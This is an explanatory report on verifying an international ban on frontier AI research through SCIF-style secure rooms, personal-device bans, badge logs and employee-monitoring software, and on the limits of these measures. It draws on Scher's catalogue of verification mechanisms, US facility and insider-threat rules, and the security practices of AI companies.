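# Secure workplaces and device restrictions for researchers on sensitive AI projects

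## The proposal and the problem it answers

Secure workplaces and device restrictions are a proposed way to check that AI researchers obey a ban on certain kinds of AI research. People with the skills to break the ban would work in guarded rooms, without phones or other personal electronics, on computers that record what they do. The proposal is part of the study of verification, or how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it. It is modeled on the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the US government has accredited for handling its most closely held intelligence. A SCIF is one kind of device-free workplace, where people must leave phones, watches and other personal electronics outside.

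### Why a ban needs a check

A government that halts a line of AI research may lose the lead to a rival that continues in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI for this reason, even when they share fears about the technology. It cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a sign that a common danger can lead rival powers to cooperate quickly, but adds that states might still cooperate only if each can verify what the others do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well the parties can verify it.

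Diplomacy on AI has so far moved faster than the development of ways to check what countries agree to. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By late November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

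The same difficulty arises inside a single country. In 2026 the Trump administration asked leading AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026; reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether all of them did. The public had no way to find out, because the talks stayed secret for months and the companies police themselves. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, is now considering tighter restrictions, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

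### The draft agreement behind the proposal

Scher (2026) proposes the workplace measure in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which assumes a particular draft treaty as its setting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented that draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to postpone AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both computing power and research. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a chip) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in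 a monitored facility. The research limits would cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The drafters concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

Scher and colleagues also concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their case for it here rests on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a capability that takes 16 chips today would take a single chip in about two and a half years, and a model that takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in a little over four. A limit on chips alone would therefore have to tighten every year, until it covered ordinary home computers.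 Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) addresses a different question, how such an agreement should end, but accepts that a cap on training compute would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

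Research is harder to monitor than hardware because testing a promising idea may take only a few chips. The 2025 draft uses "restricted research" for all research the treaty would regulate, and divides it into controlled and banned work. In the 2026 paper, Scher uses the term only for banned work, which is clearer, so this report does the same. Restricted research is AI research that a law or international agreement prohibits, while controlled research is legal but must remain open to monitoring. Covert research is restricted research that people carry out in secret, inside or outside a known organisation.

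### What the measure consists of

In a one-paragraph entry titled "Controlled work environments to prevent evasion", Scher proposes requiring high-risk researchers and organisations to work in SCIFs or other secured environments without access to personal devices. "High-risk" describes people and organisations whose skills, resources or lawful work make impactful restricted research relatively likely, and does not imply wrongdoing. Scher's examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. Computers and phones issued and managed by employers would have to run monitoring software. Governments would also borrow methods that companies use to detect undisclosed second jobs, such as network monitoring and badge logs, which record when an access card opened which door.

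The paragraph opens with the instruction to "augment employee-monitoring software", and the measure makes sense only as a supplement to that software, which records what a user does on a work device or network. Many companies already run some version of it, including data loss prevention, which flags or blocks sensitive data leaving a device or network. Scher adds oversight by inspectors, who check compliance for the body that verifies the agreement and do not answer to the employer.

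Such software cannot monitor a private laptop on the same desk. A researcher could read an experimental result on the monitored screen, type the idea into a personal phone and send it to a covert project, and the log on the work computer would look normal. A ban on personal devices closes that route while the researcher is in the room, so any forbidden work done there would have to use a computer that keeps a record. Badge logs and network records add a rough account of the researcher's time. Long absences from the building, or a work computer that sits idle through a supposedly busy week, would give an inspector a reason to ask questions.

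Scher recommends this arrangement where states worry that monitoring alone will not stop high-risk researchers from doing restricted work covertly. The restrictions apply only at the workplace, so they make evasion harder only during working hours.

### Where it stands among 28 mechanisms

The paper is a catalogue of 28 mechanisms in four groups, with the mechanisms in each group listed in descending order of priority. Scher presents it as early work.

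| Group | Mechanisms | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Controlled work environments |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of AI training for novel methods | Restricting chips to approved models |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data from spreading |

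Controlled work environments rank last of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations, those that have identified themselves to the verifying body and accepted monitoring. Employee-monitoring software, which controlled environments are meant to strengthen, ranks third. The order is Scher's own informal judgement, without scores, of each mechanism's effectiveness against drawbacks such as loss of privacy and difficulty of implementation. Scher left the least promising ideas out of the catalogue, so even the mechanism ranked last was considered more promising than those.

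Other documents from the same institute give it little more prominence. In the conclusion, Scher favours whistleblowers and intelligence gathering against covert projects, and automated review of code and AI use inside declared organisations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers highlights automated reviews and whistleblower protections. The 2025 draft treaty's article on verifying research restrictions lists interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment status, and auditors stationed inside selected organisations. A version of *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds researchers' "whereabouts" to the employment check, which is closer to a badge log. Neither version mentions secure rooms, though both allow for measures beyond those listed.

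### Whom a workplace rule could reach

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project that the verifying body may not even suspect exists. It would have very good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. The second is an established, publicly known company or laboratory that is very good at AI and generally obeys the law, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect. The third consists of rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act from ideological conviction and would probably progress slowly unless they found a new approach.

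Only the known company is an obvious place to apply a workplace rule, because it has an address, a payroll, computers that it manages and a lawful business to lose. Even there, two different things could go wrong. First, an employee might secretly work for a covert project. This employee would be an insider, someone who misuses authorised access, and the employer would have its own reasons to help find out. Second, the managers themselves might direct the restricted research. Checks for second jobs would not detect this, because the forbidden work would be the staff's actual job. They would arrive on time, use their assigned computers and leave normal badge records. Inspectors would have to examine the content of the work, through code review or on-site auditors, and would need records that the company could not edit.

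The rule cannot directly reach a secret state project, because a government that hides a laboratory will not let inspectors control access to it. The rule could still hinder the project if it needs experts who work at declared companies. Those experts would have to either resign, which an employment check might reveal, or contribute only when nobody is watching them. How much this hinders the project depends on how few people have the necessary skills and how much of the work still requires people. Scher expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Keeping human researchers away from personal laptops does not restrict an AI model running in a hidden data centre, and Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem for verification as a whole.

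Rogue academics fall somewhere in between. Scher's wording covers high-risk researchers as well as high-risk organisations, so a government could in principle require a university scientist with the right expertise to work in a secured room. It would first have to identify that scientist as high-risk, and it would also have to provide the room in an institution where people work from home, share code publicly and move between projects. Someone with no employer and a few rented chips has no workplace for a government to control.

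### Three purposes of a secure room

Plans for AI companies already include secure rooms, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with a research ban. The most common reason is to protect secrets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable state intelligence services. Systems with access to the most sensitive models would sit in "Red Zones", which follow the US construction rules for SCIFs and allow no wireless devices. The standard's objectives are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a company's models and research, so the adversaries it guards against are thieves and saboteurs.

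A room for verification must instead show outsiders that no forbidden work is happening inside. The physical features may be identical, and a company that has already built Red Zones could easily add a device ban to an agreement. But good security does not prove compliance, for reasons that go beyond the room's physical design.

One problem is who has authority over the room. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, and the company runs its own clearance scheme. That is reasonable when the company is protecting its own property, but it gives no assurance to a foreign government that suspects the company or the state behind it. A government SCIF has this problem to a greater degree, since the accrediting government may be the party whose compliance is in doubt.

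The rules of a secure room also cover who enters and what leaves, but not the subject of the work. A team could spend a year on restricted research inside a SCIF without breaking any of the building's rules. A secret state project would want such a building because the shielding would hinder inspectors as well as spies, by blocking sound, radio signals and network traffic that might have hinted at the activity inside.

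Outsiders therefore need separate evidence about the work itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* describes a facility that handles dangerous data, whose operators want to assure others that they are not training powerful AI models on it, without revealing what they are doing instead. It proposes a verification device on the chips, together with measures that stop the data from leaving for processing elsewhere. Physical security can help keep the data inside, but it cannot verify what the chips are doing. The equivalent for human researchers would be inspectors who can confirm that the device ban is real, rely on the logs, and compare what people do with what they have declared. Each of those powers exposes some of the secrets the room is meant to protect, which is why Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality as a basic requirement of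 verification. Scher suggests automated analysis of the monitoring data as a partial remedy.

A rule against phones and cameras may also make it harder for employees to carry out evidence of a violation, and whistleblowers are first on Scher's list of mechanisms for covert projects. A secure workplace intended for verification would need a protected way for staff to reach inspectors. Otherwise, it could weaken whistleblowing while strengthening a less promising mechanism.

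Plans for outside audits also use secure rooms, in this case to monitor the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors work on company premises or on monitored company devices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a SCIF at the developer's headquarters for the most sensitive material. These arrangements are meant to let auditors examine a model without stealing it, but they don't show auditors what the company's own researchers are doing.

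### An untested measure

Nobody has yet used controlled workplaces to verify a ban on AI research, so the available evidence comes from related activities. Facility standards describe what a device-free workplace requires in practice. The documentation of monitoring software shows what a work computer can record, and employers' records show how companies have caught people with second jobs. Spy and trade-secret cases show how insiders have got around similar controls. Experiments test whether monitoring deters or detects misconduct, and what share of innocent people it wrongly flags (the false alarm rate). The false alarm rate matters most when only a small share of the monitored group is breaking the rule (a low base rate), as would probably be the case among researchers at law-abiding companies. Estimates of how many people and chips covert research needs help indicate how much of it a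 workplace rule could reach. Surveys and court decisions help indicate what researchers would tolerate and what the law would allow.

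## Facility rules: how secure rooms and device-free workplaces operate

The US government publishes its rules for secure rooms, known as SCIFs. The governing order is *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 705, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The three-page directive sets out who may approve a SCIF and who may grant exceptions. Builders and security officers work from a much longer manual, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which specifies details as small as the spacing of screws in the walls.

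The manual in force is version 1.5.1, from July 2021, although some recent accounts suggest otherwise. *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), by the property and contracting lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, describes a new edition with compulsory radio shielding. But according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's advice to government contractors, version 1.5.1 still governs and a revision is still to come. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every SCIF in the country to meet the directive's requirements by the end of 2028, according to Fisher's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). On 4 May 2026 the government withdrew its demand that contractors file plans for meeting the standard, which left them without a common deadline.

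The manual is meant to stop secrets from leaking through stray signals, accidental observation or disclosure to the wrong people, and to detect break-ins. Some of its rules apply to a research ban better than others.

### How a room gets approved

No one may handle protected material in a room until an accrediting official has approved the room. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Lynch and Heup, 2024), a training course for US Navy engineers, sets out the steps. An office that wants a SCIF must first show that it needs one and that no existing SCIF would meet that need. A site security manager then writes a plan to keep the construction secure, and a specialist checks whether the design could let signals leak. The official approves the design before construction starts, inspects the finished room and accredits it.

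A fence, a guard force or a controlled lobby around the SCIF counts as "security in depth", which lets the accrediting official relax the requirements for the walls and allow up to 15 minutes for the response to an alarm. The official can also accept an unusual construction method if it protects at least as well as the standard one. A room that falls short of the standard or exceeds it needs a waiver, which under the directive must come from someone other than the accrediting official. Exceeding the standard probably requires a waiver because the directive expects agencies to share SCIFs, which would be difficult if each agency added its own demands.

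Two accredited rooms can therefore differ considerably. An inspector would have to read a room's file, including any waivers, to learn how well the room controls people and devices, because the certificate would not show the differences.

### Walls, alarms and entry

A standard SCIF wall is an office wall with extra layers. It has three sheets of plasterboard, one outside and two inside, fixed to metal or wooden studs with sound-absorbing material between them and sealant along the floor and ceiling. If staff leave classified papers out overnight and the building has no outer layer of security, the builder must add steel mesh or plywood. Only a vault needs eight inches of reinforced concrete. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, writes that most people would not notice a secure area except for its odd locks, heavy doors and lack of personal devices.

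The walls must muffle loud speech so that someone outside can hear it faintly but not understand it. Conference rooms and other places with amplified sound must meet a stricter limit. According to the manual, these limits are meant to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception with technical equipment.

Alarms protect the room when it is empty. To test the motion sensors, a tester walks four steps at one step per second, pauses, and repeats the walk from different directions. The sensors must respond in at least three of every four trials. A switch on the door must trip before the door opens by more than its own thickness. Guards treat every alarm as a break-in until someone finds the cause, and a cleared employee must come and inspect the room, normally within an hour. These alarms would not detect a researcher with a valid badge doing forbidden work during office hours,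 but the system records who switches the alarm on and off, so an inspector could see who opened the room at night.

Entry control is more useful for checking on staff. The manual's preferred method is to have a cleared person at the entrance who recognises everyone coming in. Where that is impractical, an automatic system must check two of three things: a badge, a personal code and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system may admit no more than one unauthorised person in 10,000 and refuse no more than one authorised person in 1,000. If 500 authorised people each entered twice a day, a system at the refusal limit would wrongly turn someone away about once a day.

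The badge log for a door that meets those limits is fairly certain to identify the right person, but it is weaker evidence of how long anyone stayed. The manual's list of required records includes entries but not exits, and an employee may let a colleague in after checking that the colleague has permission. To reconstruct a researcher's working hours, an inspector would also need card readers at the exit and a rule that everyone use their own badge.

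Secrecy and verification also conflict over cameras. A camera may cover the entrance, but it must not show its operator classified material through the open door. Alarm systems may not include audio or video monitoring inside the room without special approval and protective measures. An inspector might want video from inside the room to check whether someone at a desk has taken out a phone.

### Separate networks and stray signals

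A SCIF can contain ordinary computers alongside classified ones if the systems are kept separate. Lynch and Heup use the customary terms "red" for a network that carries unencrypted secrets and "black" for one that carries only unclassified or encrypted information. Staff must account for every cable from the point where it enters the room, and they remove or neutralise unused wires. Telephones must not transmit sound from the room when they are hung up. Wireless equipment needs approval from a specialist in stray signals, the accrediting official and the authority responsible for the computer systems.

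The specialist's field is TEMPEST, the study and control of signals that electronic equipment gives off by accident and that an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct the data. Fisher compares a finished SCIF to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The 2021 manual requires radio shielding only when the specialist calls for it, in rooms whose signals would otherwise be too strong at the edge of the surrounding space that security staff can inspect. In January 2023, the Navy made radio countermeasures compulsory in all its new SCIFs.

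Shielding a room would help somewhat to enforce a research ban, because a phone hidden inside would have trouble transmitting through the metal, but the phone could still take photographs and send them later. The wired connections matter more, because AI researchers rarely run large experiments on the computer in front of them; they send jobs to chips in a data centre. A company that moved its researchers into secure rooms would have to build a protected link from each room to its chips, and an inspector could watch that link for forbidden experiments. A researcher who also needs public code and published papers would want a second computer connected to the internet, and inspectors would need to watch that connection too.

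### A working day in a SCIF

If an AI company housed its researchers in a SCIF that followed the 2021 manual, a researcher arriving for work would first pass any outer barrier, perhaps a fence or a lobby with its own card reader. The researcher would then have to leave their phone outside the SCIF, typically in a locker. The walls and door would not stop someone from carrying a phone in a coat pocket, and the manual lists phone detectors only as an optional measure. If the site had no detector and nobody searched coats, the company would be trusting its staff to comply and would have no record of who did.

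The badge and code at the door keep strangers out and record the researcher's entry, but they don't detect what the researcher is carrying.

The researcher then logs in to a work computer. Separate cabling can keep that computer off the internet, and the site must have procedures for any storage device that someone brings in or takes out. The manual governs the room and a different directive covers computer security, so how much of the day's work is recorded depends on the monitoring software. Some SCIFs contain inner areas for especially restricted projects. Screens there must face away from doorways or have privacy filters, so that colleagues without the right approval cannot read them. A filter protects the project, but it also means that fewer people can notice forbidden work.

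When a technician without a clearance comes to repair the air conditioning, a cleared escort watches the technician throughout the visit, and a light or sign warns everyone else in the room. The manual requires more detailed records of this visit than of an employee's workday. The visitor log lists the technician's name, employer and citizenship, the purpose and time of the visit, and the person responsible for it. The security officer keeps the log for two years.

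Security staff may search employees and their belongings to deter people from removing secrets or bringing in banned items. They follow a procedure that the accrediting official has approved, but the manual sets no minimum number of searches. A guard might find printed results in a researcher's bag, and that possibility may be enough to discourage most people from taking them, but a search can't find results that the researcher has memorised.

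The last person to leave in the evening sets the alarm, and the system records who set it. If someone forgets, the security manager receives a report and keeps it for two years. Researchers collect their phones on the way out, after which no facility rules apply.

### Phones, watches and medical devices

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules allow some electronic devices, including personal ones, in a SCIF. Whether a device is allowed depends on what it can record or transmit, who owns it and where the SCIF is.

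| Risk level | Examples | What the accrediting official may allow in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Calculators, receive-only pagers and radios | Entry without extra measures |
| Medium | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets, devices with microphones | Entry after measures that reduce the risk to low, such as disabling the microphone |
| High | Smartphones, cameras, devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Entry for official business if the government or a contractor owns the device and extra measures reduce the risk to low |

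An ordinary smartwatch would fall into the high-risk group because of its Bluetooth radio. The manual bans personally owned devices from SCIFs outside the United States. Anyone allowed to bring in a medium- or high-risk device must sign an agreement that lets the government seize it for forensic examination. A site that allows such devices must also keep a list of them, with the permitted use and remaining risk of each.

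That list and the right to examine devices would help inspectors check a research ban. But if a company's own security chief could approve exceptions, a manager who wanted to hide restricted research could get them for the people doing it. An agreement would have to require someone outside the company to approve exceptions, or at least let inspectors see every one.

Medical devices are harder to keep out. Many hearing aids and glucose monitors now contain a Bluetooth radio, and some work with a phone. US disability law applies inside a SCIF, so an agency has to review each device for security problems, and the accrediting official may then approve it. *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well this works. The auditors visited 22 SCIFs at nine facilities, a sample too small to represent all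 SCIFs. Agencies had made progress, for example by providing more videophones and interpreters for deaf employees. But SCIFs differed from one another, one agency did not always accept a device that another had approved, and new technology kept creating new cases. The auditors also found doors and workspaces that people with some disabilities could not use.

ODNI agreed in March 2024 to a GAO recommendation to improve its guidance on checking accessibility during inspections, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and agencies, has asked for consistent rules on medical and fitness devices and for more zones where SCIF staff can make personal calls. From its first day, an AI company would face the same requests from employees who never expected to give up their phones at work.

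### What a secure room costs

Official figures for the cost of building a SCIF are scarce. The closest is in *Buildout of SCIF* (2025), a notice from FEMA, the US disaster agency, seeking builders for a SCIF at its emergency centre in Virginia. FEMA estimated that the work, which included a cooling unit, would cost $6 million to $8 million and take two years. The trade magazine Area Development put the average cost in 2025 at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Fisher's estimate of several times the cost of ordinary office space is vaguer but consistent with this.

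At those prices, and at 150 square feet per person, secure rooms for 500 researchers would cost roughly $26 million to $75 million, excluding guards, staff to run the rooms and links to data centres. A leading AI company could afford that, but a university department probably could not.

Time may be the greater obstacle. Cushman & Wakefield estimate that planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer, while Stolley and colleagues estimate 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone and expect delays as demand grows. Renovating an older building can cost more than building a new one, and staff have to work elsewhere during the work. A government that wanted device-free workplaces ready when a research ban took effect would have to start building them a year or two earlier, or begin with a simpler setup. An ordinary locked office with lockers, a phone detector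 and a guard would provide most of what a device ban needs. A research ban could work without soundproofing and TEMPEST measures, which protect secrets from outsiders.

### Secure areas in private companies

Device-free work is already routine in part of the private sector. Fisher counts more than ten thousand secure areas in American businesses of all sizes. The most common type is the open storage area, which the Department of Defense uses for classified information that does not need a SCIF, such as the design of military hardware. These areas have reinforced walls, heavy doors, complex locks and alarms, and they can be large enough for manufacturing. Engineers and factory workers at these companies do demanding technical work without their phones.

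Defence contractors accept the rules because they want government contracts. A contractor that breaks the rules can lose its accreditation and, with it, those contracts. Its employees chose classified work and went through security clearance to get it. A research ban would impose similar rules on AI companies and researchers who had made no such choice.

AI companies have begun to close off parts of their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its offices, and it keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents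 need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff, and it told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider threats.

These measures resemble the entry controls of a SCIF. They limit who can enter a room, but none of them bans personal devices. Turnstiles with card readers would also supply the badge logs that Scher wants inspectors to use.

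Physical barriers also do little to protect information that staff can reach from their own computers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a republished Reuters report, appeared after OpenAI had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search that much material. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

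OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. It said much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the numerical values that make up its models. One source agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another said the executive who now leads an effort to secure the company's internal systems moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The complaints come from unnamed people, some of them former employees, and OpenAI has a reputation to protect, so neither account is enough to judge how good the controls are today. Both sides agree that access used to be broader than it is now.

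That tightening also makes violations of a research ban harder to detect. When hundreds of employees can read a project's code, any of them might notice forbidden work and report it, and an inspector has one place to look. Dividing the code among small teams hinders spies, but it also makes it harder for potential whistleblowers to spot violations. Inspectors would need access to every team's code, which is more than the company gives most of its own staff.

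The strictest plans for AI companies would make their workplaces much more like a SCIF. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, a US research institute, defined for protecting AI models. The draft SL5 standard turns that level into workplace rules, including the Red Zones without wireless devices.

### Letting auditors study models in secure rooms

One plan to hold outside audits in secure rooms, by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, starts from two leaks. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) leaked from the French company Mistral, reportedly through an employee of a business partner. Meta's LLaMA model had earlier appeared on the forum 4chan a week after it was announced. Companies might respond to such leaks by letting outsiders send questions to a model without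 giving them a copy. The three researchers consider that too restrictive for a serious audit, because an auditor who sees only the answers can miss hidden flaws and can hardly study how the model works inside.

The paper proposes letting auditors work with the full model in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room that they cannot carry the model out of. A cheaper version is a locked-down laptop that has no USB port, printer or external display and can only connect to the company's research system. Software would watch for unusual behaviour and lock the laptop if necessary. The paper suggests that SCIFs could be worthwhile if they were located in AI hubs and at universities, but it leaves the calculation for later. It also leaves open whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of two or ten.

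Secure rooms and device-free workplaces both slow the flow of information to the speed at which a person can read and type, which protects a model very well. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, and someone copying it from the screen at 200 characters a minute would need more than a thousand years. But an idea for a better training method might take five minutes to write down. A research ban mostly targets ideas and experiments of this kind, so controls that reliably prevent the theft of a model could fail to stop a researcher from helping a covert project.

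The laptop has another weakness as a verification tool, because nothing keeps personal devices away from it when the researcher works at home. It can't replace the secure room, but it would give inspectors a useful and dependable record of authorised work.

### Who checks that people follow the rules

Under the US manual, the accrediting official or a deputy inspects a SCIF before it opens. After that, inspections take place at least once every five years, with the frequency depending on the threat, the sensitivity of the work and the site's record. The SCIF's own security officer also inspects it every year and sends the results to the accrediting official. Inspectors can arrive at short notice and outside working hours, and staff must admit them without delay.

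Inspectors must hold the right US clearance. Only teams that belong to the US government or work under its sponsorship may search the room for hidden listening devices. The manual has a chapter on foreign officers who work in American SCIFs, the secure rooms used for classified intelligence, but it covers only "second parties", the close intelligence allies Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Under these rules, a Chinese inspector checking an American company under a treaty could not enter. The parties to the treaty would need to keep AI research in secure rooms outside the classified system, or negotiate new rules for access.

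An inspection every five years would also be far too rare, because a company could do a great deal of restricted research in that time. Annual self-inspections would be worth little if the company's managers were directing that research. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such systems work less well when leadership, compliance checks or enforcement is weak, or when requirements are unclear. The strictest of their options for AI companies would combine audits and in-person inspections with quarterly risk reports, government attempts to break in and protection for whistleblowers. They expect this option to provide the most security and place the heaviest burden on industry. It is meant to prevent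 theft, but the same inspectors could also check compliance with a device ban during their visits.

Agencies did not fully follow even a clear SCIF rule about reporting rooms. The 2010 directive requires a central inventory of SCIFs, and agencies have 30 days to report a new room or a change. GAO compared the inventory with the records of the agencies that accredit SCIFs and found the inventory incomplete. Reporting that a room exists is about the easiest duty in the system, and it is much easier to check than whether everyone inside has left their phone in a locker.

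The directive and the manual are good evidence of what the rules are meant to prevent and how the room designs are meant to prevent it. Other records are needed to show how often employees carry phones in anyway and whether the rules change what anyone works on. Security officers must keep reports of violations involving the automated entry systems for five years or until any investigation ends, whichever is later. A body verifying a research ban would want those reports, the number of searches at each site, and the number of phones found in them before relying on a certificate of accreditation.

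## Device rules: what monitoring software records on work computers

Lockers keep phones out of a secure room, but recording what researchers do at their desks requires software on their work computers and the network those computers connect to. Scher names three kinds of software that companies and classified government offices already use widely: data loss prevention, endpoint detection and response, and logs of what people do in particular applications. Employers often add central control of the devices and statistical analysis of the logs. They use most of these tools to stop hackers and thieves, which limits how well the tools can detect forbidden research.

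### Five layers of monitoring

| Layer | Data collected | What triggers an alert | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device management | List of devices, their settings and installed programs | An unapproved program or a safeguard switched off | IT staff |
| Endpoint detection and response | Programs started, files changed, network connections | Behaviour typical of an intrusion | Security analysts |
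| Data loss prevention | Content and destination of emails, uploads and copied files | Sensitive material heading somewhere it should not go | Security or compliance staff, sometimes the user |
| User activity monitoring | Keystrokes, screen images, messages, use of files and applications | A rule that analysts have written about users' actions | A small insider-threat team |
| Behaviour analytics | Logs from the other layers, often with badge and personnel records | A departure from the person's own past or from colleagues' behaviour | The same team |

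The other tools depend on device management. The IT department enrols each laptop or phone in a central system that installs software, enforces settings and reports changes. Under the strictest settings, the computer runs only programs on an approved list. That works for an accountant who needs a dozen programs, but researchers write new ones as part of their job. A company can approve a programming language and the usual tools, but it can't approve every script in advance. An inspector would get a list of machines and some confidence in their settings, but would learn little about the research.

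Endpoint detection and response software looks for signs that an intruder has broken into a computer, or "endpoint". A background program, called an agent, sends a central server a record of which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. If a text document launches a program that contacts an unknown server, the system alerts an analyst and can disconnect the computer from the network. An employee who runs a forbidden experiment with the company's usual tools may produce no such signs, because nobody has broken in. The record could still show an investigator later what ran on a given day.

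Data loss prevention software checks outgoing emails, uploads and files copied to USB drives for known patterns, labels that staff have attached to files, or digital fingerprints of sensitive documents. The employer can set it to block the transfer, warn the user or only record the event. It works best when the employer can describe the sensitive material in advance. It does not help when someone runs a forbidden experiment entirely inside the company, because no data leaves.

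User activity monitoring is the most intrusive layer. Everfox's *EverShield User Activity Monitoring (UAM)* (2025), a product datasheet, lists keystrokes, communication channels, applications, running processes, removable drives and other attached devices among the things the product monitors. According to DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024), the company's software continuously records metadata, such as which files and windows a user opened and when, but captures the screen and keystrokes only after someone has singled out a user for closer observation.

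DTEX puts the metadata at 5 megabytes per user per day. For 500 researchers over 250 working days, that is 625 gigabytes a year, enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. An inspector would therefore spend very little on storage and much more on interpreting the records. Vendors' documents are good evidence of what their products collect but weak evidence of how often those products catch anyone, which independent tests should measure.

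Behaviour analytics software is meant to reduce how much recorded activity people have to review. It works out what is normal for a person and for colleagues in similar jobs, then scores departures from that. An engineer who usually opens 40 files a day and suddenly opens 4,000 would get a high score. CSF Tools' *DE.CM-03*, a copy of one part of the US government's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, gives such software as an example of how to detect insider threats.

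Comparing a person's activity with their own past and their colleagues' behaviour is reliable only if both were acceptable. If managers move a whole team to restricted research, every member will look like the others, and the software will soon treat the new work as normal. But when a ban starts, thousands of law-abiding researchers would change projects at once, and nearly all of them would look unusual for some weeks.

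### The US rules for insider threats

The US government has the most complete written rules for using these tools together. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which President Obama issued that October, requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created what is now the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) to write common standards. Agencies must assess their own compliance and report the results every year, and let the task force assess it independently.

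Obama issued the minimum standards in November 2012, and NITTF's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces them with the order. Agencies must be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks. Employees with clearances sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them, and they see a reminder in a banner on the network. The insider-threat team also gets access to building-entry records, travel records, financial disclosures, print logs and requests for permission to do outside work. The government therefore already combines most of the records Scher would give to inspectors when it monitors its own staff.

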